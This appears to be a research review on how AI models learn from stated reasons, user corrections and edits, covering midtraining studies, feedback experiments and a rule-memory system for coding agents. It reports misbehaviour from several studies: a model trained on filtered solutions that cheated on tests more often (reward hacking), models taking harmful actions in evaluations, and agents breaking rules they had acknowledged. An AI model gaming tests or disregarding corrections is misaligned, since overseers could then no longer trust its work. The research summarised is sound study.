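Nobody has explained the result in the third row. De la Fuente and Conmy suggest that a sentence about a set of problems may lead the model to treat every request as a problem with a formatted answer. Another possibility is that any fixed opening becomes a cue. If the model learns to begin with a certain sentence and end with a box, starting a reply about gifts with that sentence might be enough to make it add the box. This could also explain some of the effect of the stated policy.

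Whatever its cause, this result changes how to read the other experiments. The policy added 84 percentage points compared with no sentence, but 32 compared with the most effective irrelevant sentence. An experimenter who had tested only the conditions in the first two rows would have attributed the entire gain to the sentence's content. Li and colleagues' subrules are the right kind of control, because they add the same amount of relevant text without the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues matched the number of responses but had no version with equally long and polished responses that lacked the ethics.

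De la Fuente and Conmy came closer to such a control in an experiment on animal welfare. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, answered questions such as whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider. In one version of the data, it recommends moving the spider outside because spiders may have experiences that matter. In another, it gives the same advice but the reason is that moving the spider avoids mess. The two versions recommend the same behaviour in roughly the same detail and differ only in the kind of reason they give.

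Models trained on the first version showed more concern for animals on 200 new requests, and they gave normal answers to coding questions, which don't involve animals. But the score measures how much concern a response expresses, and a model trained on answers that mention suffering will naturally mention it. A stricter test would use cases where the two reasons support different actions. For example, researchers could check whether the two models give different advice about a cheap trap that kills spiders without any mess.

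### Bad reasons and missing reasons

If reasons matter, then bad ones should do harm even when the answers are right. The LessWrong forum post *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports an experiment on this. The researchers told a model to cheat on programming problems by writing code just to pass the tests. They kept only the solutions that didn't cheat, removed the instruction, and trained models on what was left. GPT-4o cheated more after this training than before.

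The reasoning that came with the answers probably caused the increase in cheating. About half of it mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Two stronger models, which had already cheated a lot, cheated less after the training, but still more than after training on ordinary honest solutions. One reader proposed training on the answers alone and predicted that most of the increase would disappear. The researchers agreed that this would be a valuable check but hadn't run it, so the role of the reasoning is unproven.

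Good behaviour can also generalise widely without anyone first writing documents that explain the reasons for it. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations. It did better on 44 of 53 other tests than a model given the same amount of training. Training only on conversations about health still improved its results on tests of deception and cheating in other fields.

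This counts against any claim that examples without reasons teach only narrow habits, though the training may not have been entirely free of reasons. One of the rewarded traits was the ability to explain one's own thinking, and a model may infer reasons for rewarded behaviour on its own. The scenarios also covered many kinds of pressure and conflicting incentives, whereas the maths problems in the boxing experiment were all alike. Examples that vary enough can rule out the wrong explanations even if nobody states the right one, as the changed glove order did for the hospital agent.

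### What other groups found

Anthropic has an interest in its methods working. Its staff wrote or supervised the two studies that report the largest drops in misconduct, and its models generated much of the training text. Kutasov and colleagues also relied on an assessment that the company designed, and they acknowledge that their tests can't rule out misconduct in situations they didn't think of. Results from outside the company therefore deserve extra weight.

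De la Fuente and Conmy retested a Qwen3-32B model that Li and colleagues had released after fine-tuning it on examples with reasoning but without the documents. They confirmed that it behaved more safely, taking harmful actions about 10% of the time, compared with more than 40% for the original Qwen model. But it was also worse at answering difficult science questions, a drawback Li and colleagues hadn't measured. It got 46% right, compared with about 70% for the original, partly because it often failed to finish with an answer.

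The learner apparently lost ability because another model, Claude, had written the reasoning. In the smaller experiments, when the learner rewrote the reasons in its own style, it kept more of its ability but learned the behaviour less strongly. Mixing in some generic questions with the learner's own answers solved most of the problem. An expert's explanations might have similar side effects, since the model didn't write those either, but none of these experiments tested explanations written by people.

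OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a more discouraging result. The company trained a model about the size of its 2025 model o4-mini on 230,000 documents from an earlier study, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). The documents describe AIs choosing a good action over a bad one and give the reasons for the choice. The company then trained the model with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. Training on the documents still helped with similar multiple-choice questions, but in realistic tasks with tools, the model behaved no better than one that hadn't seen them.

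OpenAI also trained a model on the opposite documents, in which AIs choose the bad action. In most of the chat tests, it behaved about as well as the first model, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. Perhaps reading about the subject made these issues more prominent, whichever way the stories went. That would resemble the effect of the irrelevant sentence, on a larger scale. Unlike Li and colleagues, however, OpenAI did not follow the documents with examples of good behaviour. Li and colleagues found that documents had much less effect without examples.

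### A few examples against many documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for where the method fails. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter requiring them to share work fairly among qualified crews, and others on documents about clerks who hire the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the fair choice was also the cheapest.

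In later tests where following the charter meant not choosing the cheapest crew, the models trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the models trained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This agrees with the cheese experiment, which used a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 110 billion.

Then the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk chose a cheaper crew than the one the charter called for. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it had been trained on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about the charter.

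Baines and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is brittle, but the model's response was sensible in one respect. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so they were evidence for neither. In every example where the two motives led to different choices, the clerk had chosen profit. A learner using Bayes' rule might well have revised its conclusion too, and people generally want an agent to give up a theory about their reasons when their choices contradict it.

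Real corrections contain mistakes. Suppose a manager explains her reason carefully but goes against it in a few hurried decisions, and those are the only ones that test it. The agent could learn to follow her mistakes, and it might give no sign of this. In ordinary conversation, the retrained model endorsed the charter about as often as before. Some models trained by reinforcement learning quoted the charter in their reasoning but still picked the cheaper crew.

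Baines and colleagues also tested whether the documents could teach rules that the examples never demonstrated. In this test, the examples followed the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. For the other two, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses but contained no worked cases. In a separate experiment with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of the language's rules made the models worse at following the rest.

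These clauses are arbitrary, like the rules of a game, and a model can't work out one from another. A reason is supposed to help a model do that by showing what different rules have in common. So the result is better evidence about how well models learn descriptions than about whether understanding a purpose lets them fill in missing rules. It's still bad news for anyone who hopes to write a behaviour down once and never demonstrate it. The researchers ran most versions only once, and they note that AI companies may have better unpublished methods.

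### How long the lesson lasts

An agent can also lose a reason it has learned. De la Fuente and Conmy further trained two of Li and colleagues' finished models on ordinary requests that had nothing to do with shutdowns or ethics. One model had been trained on the documents about the spec before fine-tuning, and the other had only been fine-tuned. Nothing in the new training material encouraged misconduct, and the models' scores on science questions recovered.

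At the worst point, the model that had only been fine-tuned had lost 88% of its improvement in behaviour, while the one also trained on the documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sizes are uncertain, but the gap is wide. *Alignment Pretraining* cites the possible explanation that models tend to drift back towards behaviour they learned in the earliest and longest stage of training. Documents that resemble the material from that stage may therefore have a more lasting effect than a few thousand conversations.

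The order of training also matters. When the researchers mixed ordinary requests in with the lessons from the start, harmful actions stayed at about 4%. In an earlier run that added ordinary requests only after the lessons, harmful actions returned to roughly the level of the untrained model.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of their documents survived reinforcement learning and added to its benefits. But they used tasks meant to make the model less harmful, which pushed it in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's later training, on mathematics and programming, didn't have that aim, and the effect mostly faded. A company that keeps retraining an agent, as Cursor does every few hours, can't assume that the agent retains what it learned last month. To check, it would have to keep the changed cases and run them again after each update.

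### Where the reasons came from

In nearly all of these experiments, the reasons came from researchers or from language models following a researcher's instructions. The plant biologist was the only specialist who corrected a learner's explanation, and most people could have made her correction. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about access or expression, because nobody had to find out why an expert decided something or fit the answer into a comment box at the end of a shift. The study of tutors showed that a model can infer advice from experts' replies, but in these experiments the reason was ready before training began.

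Each of the two cheese models learned the explanation it was given, and the cheese conversations were consistent with both explanations. Suppose a real shopper buys cream cheese because it's cheap, but tells an interviewer that she likes to buy American. A model trained on her purchases and her explanation might recommend an American car that she can't afford.

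## How language agents respond to corrections in tests and in use

When people use an assistant at work, it gets whatever the user types after seeing a bad answer. Nobody has prepared a reason to give it, and the user usually wants to get on with something else.

### What people type when an answer is wrong

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude on Anthropic's website from spring 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's software labelled the conversations and gave the Stanford researchers only grouped results. Something got in the user's way in 49.7% of the conversations. The model alone caused the problem in 38.6% of those cases, and the user alone in 19.4%. In the other 42.0%, the user and the model compounded each other's errors, typically because the user asked vaguely and the model guessed wrong.

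Users tried to repair the problem directly in about half of the troubled conversations. They reworded the request in 22.3% and responded passively in roughly a fifth, for instance by changing the subject or by complaining and leaving the model to find the fix. "Repair" covers pasting in a missing file, supplying the right answer and disputing a step in the model's argument, so the repair figure doesn't show how often users gave a fix, a diagnosis or a reason.

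When users challenged the model's reasoning, 81.5% of the conversations were productive, compared with 76.8% when they corrected a factual error and 61.8% for repairs in general. But people who can challenge a model's reasoning probably know the subject, and may have had easier problems to resolve, so the higher rate doesn't show that challenging the reasoning works best. An AI model also did the labeling, and it counted a conversation as productive if the trouble led to clarification, refinement or learning, whether or not the final answer was right.

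An earlier study looked more closely at the messages themselves. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand from two public collections. In long conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. They sorted the negative feedback into four types:

- The user rephrases the request.
- The user points out that the answer is wrong, without a correction.
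- The user points out that the answer is wrong and explains how to correct it.
- The user asks for something that was missing.

None of these types is specifically for messages that give a reason. "Use simpler words" and "Use simpler words, because my readers are twelve" would both fall under the third type, though only the second helps the assistant decide whether to include a diagram. The researchers also couldn't easily extend the count to thousands of conversations, because when they tried GPT-4o-mini as a labeller, it chose the right type only 49% of the time.

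Both studies cover chat, and people may well be terser with agents. In *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* (Illingworth, 2026), a professor uses the Stanford categories to count his responses to an agent's mistakes over three weeks and 366 sessions. He told the agent it was wrong and left it to fix the mistake 71.8% of the time, and rephrased his request 22.9% of the time. He named a specific error in 3.8% of cases and challenged the agent's reasoning in 1.5%. The data cover only one person, but he gives feedback for a living and would fail a student who gave it this way.

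The share of corrections that include a reason therefore remains unknown. It is probably small, since many users don't even identify the error.

A bare rejection late in a long conversation is especially hard to use. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) treats a conversation as a series of constraints the assistant must interpret. The assistant might, for example, record "18:00 or later" as "before 18:00". If the user rejects the final proposal, the assistant learns that it got at least one constraint wrong but not which one. The hospital manager's five rejections also left several explanations possible, but here the possible explanations are the assistant's own misreadings.

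### A fix, a diagnosis or just "wrong"

Comparing these kinds of feedback requires varying the feedback while keeping the mistake the same. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) did this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by planting the mistakes. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash insert one error into each, such as a reversed condition, a swapped cause and effect, or a missing crucial detail. In one example, a command meant to delete inactive users from a database deleted every user. Gemini then played the user and wrote three comments on each error, which differed in how much they revealed about it.

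Two models tried to improve the spoiled answers, with or without a comment.

| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each increase in the detail of the comments helped, especially for the smaller model. Even "wrong" was useful, because it prompted the model to keep looking. The larger model hardly needed comments, since it could find most of the errors by itself. These mistakes have right answers that a capable model has already learned, and the fix makes the reason obvious. A manager's objection to a supplier is different, because no amount of checking would reveal the late deliveries behind it.

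The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Gemini resolved 89% of the users' complaints when it could read them and 70% when it couldn't. For Qwen, the figures were 53% and 26%. An AI judge decided whether each complaint had been resolved. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the judge agreed with human annotators here only slightly more often than chance would predict.

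Before running that test, they removed any feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question. In one of their examples, someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Only 47.9% of the feedback passed this filter. Filtering makes sense for improving a model that serves everyone, but it removes the corrections that only a particular user could have made, and an agent working for one expert most needs to understand those.

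#### Judges that miss the correction

Liu and colleagues found little benefit from the content of feedback. They trained small models on answers that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in response to users' complaints, and compared them with models trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini had written from scratch. The rewritten answers mostly led to better scores on a test with short questions, but they led to worse scores on a test with longer, more detailed requests, where one score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

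Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judges instead. They took the cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two answers was better, without showing it the feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected one in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases from real conversations. A model that can't find an error without help often can't recognise the correction either, and it may reward smoother formatting.

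They did not retrain any models, so both explanations for the earlier result may be partly right. But the finding complicates any study that uses an AI judge to measure what a model has learned from an expert. The expert's corrections are most valuable where the model lacks knowledge, and a judge that lacks the same knowledge will give those corrections the least credit. This could have happened in the study of mathematics tutors, whose judge rated the expert teachers barely above GPT-4o.

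### Why a model may keep its mistake

Good feedback doesn't guarantee a good second attempt. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten chances to correct wrong answers to problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each failure, another model, GPT-4.1 mini, used the right answer, and a full solution where one existed, to explain what had gone wrong without revealing the answer. Few human supervisors would give feedback so many times or with so much information.

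The models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Detailed comments helped much more than "The answer is wrong!" On a set of competition problems, they raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick by 26.7 percentage points. But every model finished with a lower score than it would have reached by using all the accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, the models often went back to an option they had already learned was wrong. The researchers also examined the errors Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds. Depending on the task, they attributed between 63% and 100% of these errors to the model's failure to use sound feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback.

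Jiang and colleagues, who call this resistance, looked for its cause. Models were no more resistant when they had been confident in their first answer, or when the question concerned well-known people and places. Different models also resisted correction on different questions. Generating 25 new answers and discarding those that had already failed helped somewhat but didn't close the gap.

Some of the resistance may be inability, since a model told that a step is wrong must still be able to do that step correctly. In the hardest task, which required multiplying numbers by unfamiliar rules, no model got more than 20% right. These scores are out of date, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and current ones are far better at mathematics. But experts would still tend to correct agents on tasks near the limit of their ability, because that is where agents make mistakes.

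#### Copying the failed attempt

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, identifies a more mechanical cause in very small models. When an agent calls a tool and the call fails, the software around it normally adds both the call and the error message to the text that the model reads next. Gumaan measured how this changes the model's tendency to write the same call again:

change = log P(call | text after the failure) − log P(call | text before it)

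The error message made all six models more likely to repeat the failed call, the opposite of its intended effect. The models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. When there were four possible calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

The failure record could have this effect because the models don't understand the error or because they copy text in their context. To separate the two explanations, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been received. The models were still much more likely to repeat the call, and the presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat it didn't help. Deleting the whole episode was worse, because a model given the same text as before tends to make the same call again. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed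 76% of the effect.

The copying became weaker in larger models, and Gumaan tested no models close in size to those used in commercial agents. Still, the advice is easy to follow, because someone who keeps a file of corrections for an agent can describe each mistake without pasting in the rejected text.

#### Permitted alternatives

In a third experiment, the most useful feedback was a list of actions the agent was allowed to take. Ray and Goyal (*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, 2026) had two fairly small models play 50 short text adventures, with four attempts at each. In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open, so the second command failed. A program then returned one of several messages.

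| Message after a failed command | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The command isn't allowed | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Which command failed and what it was | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| The same, plus up to 12 allowed commands, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same, plus up to 12 allowed commands, as labelled data | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The list more than doubled the number of wins, but the location of the error made little difference. On 15 of the games, the models that learned only that a command wasn't allowed won no more often with eight attempts than with four.

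None of Ray and Goyal's messages explained that the chest was already open, so their result doesn't show that alternatives are better than reasons. An explanation might have worked as well as the list, and it would also apply to the next open chest. Likewise, a list of approved glove suppliers would let the hospital agent complete today's order, but the agent still wouldn't know what to do when one of them started delivering late.

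Apart from the 1,000 real complaints, all the feedback in these four experiments came from programs or from models playing users or tutors. The experiments are therefore good tests of whether a model can act on clear and accurate feedback, but human feedback is often unclear and inaccurate. All four also end when the model has fixed the current case, so none tests the model on a later case.

### Learning from a user's edits

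People edit drafts anyway, so their edits are a natural source of lessons for later tasks. In 2024 Ge Gao and colleagues set up a test in which an agent writes emails and summaries for a user with hidden preferences, such as a preference for brief summaries in bullet points. The user edits each draft, and the agent tries to write later drafts that need less editing.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) use the same test in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* and point out that one edit can train a model in three ways. Here x is the request, y is the agent's draft and y′ is the user's version.

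- The model can imitate y′.
- It can learn that the user prefers y′ to y.
- It can treat the distance between y and y′ as a cost and try to reduce it.

Which way is best depends on the user. Someone who is in a hurry may fix the greeting and leave the rest, and a model that imitates her version will learn from a text that she still doesn't like much. The comparison remains true, because her version is better than the draft. To prove results about this, Misra and colleagues assume that people edit in the right direction more often than in the wrong one, according to the equation

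q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

Here q is the probability that the user would change one text into the other, and π\* is the probability that an ideal assistant would write a given text. If the ideal assistant is three times as likely to write y′ as y, the user is three times as likely to change y into y′ as to change y′ into y. Like the formal definition of a correction, the equation has no term for the reason behind the change.

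They then trained Llama 3.1-8B on thousands of edits. A larger model simulated either a thorough user, who corrected everything, or a hurried one, who corrected only some things. The table shows how much editing new summaries needed from a thorough user, as a proportion of the draft's length.

| Training method | Trained on thorough edits | Trained on hurried edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
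| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation worked only when the edits were thorough, as the theory predicts. Combining the two methods worked far better than using either alone for summaries, but not consistently for emails. Misra and colleagues did not test the third method.

The agent also had to work out which kinds of article each preference applied to, because the simulated user wanted different styles for different kinds and the request did not identify the kind. In one failure shown in the paper, the user wanted an inquisitive style with foreshadowing and emojis, but the agent wrote a list of questions and answers. It had correctly learned that the user liked this format, but the preference applied to other articles in the set.

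A user who likes bullet points because she reads on her phone might want full paragraphs in a printed report. The simulated users had no such reasons for their preferences. Each had a list of style words, so an agent only had to learn which words went with which articles.

### TellOnce: from a correction to a checked rule

Unlike an edit, a spoken or typed correction can state its scope. For example, a user might type "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed," which limits the instruction to one project. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns such corrections into lasting rules for coding agents without retraining the model.

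1. **Detect the correction.** A language model reads the message by itself and decides whether it might contain a lasting lesson. "Refactor this file" doesn't. If in doubt, the model passes the message on.
2. **Interpret it.** A second step reads the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected and what she still accepts. It has to support its reading with exact quotations from her message.
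3. **Set the scope.** "In this project" makes this a rule for one project. An instruction that begins "for this refactor only" leaves no rule behind. If the scope is unclear, the system stores nothing.
4. **Reconcile it with old rules.** The system may revise or replace an existing rule, attach an exception to it or add a new one. It removes a rule only if the user explicitly takes it back.
5. **Compile a check.** A model writes down when the rule applies, what evidence to look at and what counts as a violation. It also invents between three and nine test cases. Another call to a model labels these cases without seeing the intended answers, and any disagreement sends the check back for revision.
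6. **Use it.** In later tasks, the system selects the relevant rules and shows them to the agent. It then checks the agent's actions, files and replies, and can demand up to three revisions.

When no reliable check is possible, a clear rule remains as written guidance. The user's current instructions always override the stored rules.

The fourth step has a precedent in ripple-down rules, which also kept exceptions attached to the rules they modified. But TellOnce has to infer scope from ordinary language. In separate tests it did this well, storing none of 48 one-off instructions and 113 of 120 lasting ones. Two AI judges agreed that it had captured the behaviour, scope and trigger correctly for 105 of the 120. In a sample of 31 rules, 19 could not be reliably checked automatically, and TellOnce correctly wrote no checks for them.

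#### Remembering a rule and following it

Zhou and colleagues studied one programmer's work with coding agents over about two months to find out whether it's enough to remember a correction. They found 142 cases in which an agent went against one of the programmer's corrections. They turned 19 of these into new tasks with 29 points to check, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files, and used the rest to build the memories. Six models attempted the tasks.

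| What the agent had to go on | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Up to five notes retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit scope and checks | 70.1% |

As the first row shows, some corrections only ask for ordinary good practice, which the models follow anyway. Even with every rule in view, the agents broke almost half of them. Some repeated a rule in their plan but didn't carry it out, or treated it as less important than finishing the job.

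Zhou and colleagues call this an "access–compliance gap", meaning that the agent has the rule available but doesn't follow it. "Access" here doesn't refer to whether the expert knows her own reasons. The gap occurs even for rules that an agent could follow without understanding the reasons for them, such as a programmer's rule to delete leftover files.

The last row combines two changes, clearer conditions and a checker that sends bad work back. A second experiment partly separates them. A language model played three users with different preferences, corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks, and then stopped correcting them for the test tasks. On ClawArena, a benchmark in which the agent's files change as it works, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went against a preference in 55.5% of its replies when it had the relevant rules as text, compared with 39.2% with the full system and 81.5% with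 the best rival system. Its success at the tasks hardly changed. In travel planning, the text of the rules accounted for most of the reduction in violations, and checking lowered them only from 14.1% to 12.6%.

Checking makes a large difference in some kinds of work by catching violations and prompting the agent to try again. An agent can pass this way even if it completely misunderstands the rule.

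These figures have other limits. The first experiment reflects one person's preferences. The second depends on simulated users, which the researchers compared with records of five real users. The simulator was good at predicting when a person would object, but its feedback matched the preference behind the objection in only 66.8% of cases. The system also found a smaller share of the stored rules relevant to a new task as its collection grew, falling from 93.3% with 47 rules to 80.0% with 497.

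In another test, the feedback was about the quality of the work instead of personal taste. A simulated user clarified requirements and pointed out problems in 60 programming tasks, and the agents then attempted 49 others. Lessons from the first set raised the scores of two models' first attempts by less than two points out of 100. This kind of improvement is closer to what an expert hopes for when she corrects an agent, but the effect was much smaller than the drop in broken rules.

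### A reason or a remembered rule

TellOnce stores what the user wants, the scope, any conditions and exceptions, and the words she used. It has no separate place for a reason. If she says "because", her explanation may be kept in the stored quotations, but the rule the agent receives contains only the requirement and its limits. Similarly, only people could use MYCIN's comment on Rule 383.

The tests don't require agents to learn the reasons behind preferences either. The simulated users' preferences came with conditions and exceptions, so the tests did measure whether an agent learned when each preference applied. But the conditions were fixed in advance, and an agent that learned them all would get a perfect score without knowing why anyone had set them.

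The rule about workarounds would make a good changed-case test because its purpose is fairly clear. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a program retries a request "because the legacy proxy closes idle connections". The proxy is an older piece of network equipment. A later programmer who doesn't know about it might delete the retry as pointless, or keep it for years after someone has replaced the proxy. The user presumably wants to prevent both mistakes. Under the check in the example, the agent may not remove or substantially change the explanation while the workaround remains.

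| New case | Following the check | Following the likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tidies the file that contains the retry | Keep the explanation | Keep the explanation |
| The company has replaced the proxy, and nothing else needs the retry | Delete both, or keep both | Delete both, or ask |
| The company has replaced the proxy, but the new one also needs a retry, because it restarts every night | Keep the old explanation | Replace it with the true one |
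| The agent adds a workaround of its own | Nothing to preserve | Write an explanation |

In the third case, the old comment is now false. An agent that understood its purpose would correct it, but the check would count that change as a violation. TellOnce lets an agent appeal a judgment once, with evidence. Appealing on the grounds that the old comment would mislead the next programmer would be better evidence of understanding than passing any number of checks.

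A researcher would first ask the user for her verdict on each case. One group of agents would then get no correction, a second the rule alone, a third the rule with her reason, and a fourth the rule with an irrelevant sentence as long as the reason. The fourth group is needed because even a remark about a set of problems changed behaviour in the training experiment with boxed answers. The researcher would have to switch off the checker, since it would push every agent back towards the wording of the rule.

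Programmers have written a lot about why comments should explain workarounds, so a less familiar reason would make the test harder. Suppose the user types the same rule, word for word, but wants the comments because an auditor reads them each quarter to see why the company changed its software. In the third case, the agent should then keep the old explanation, mark it as out of date and add the new one beneath it.
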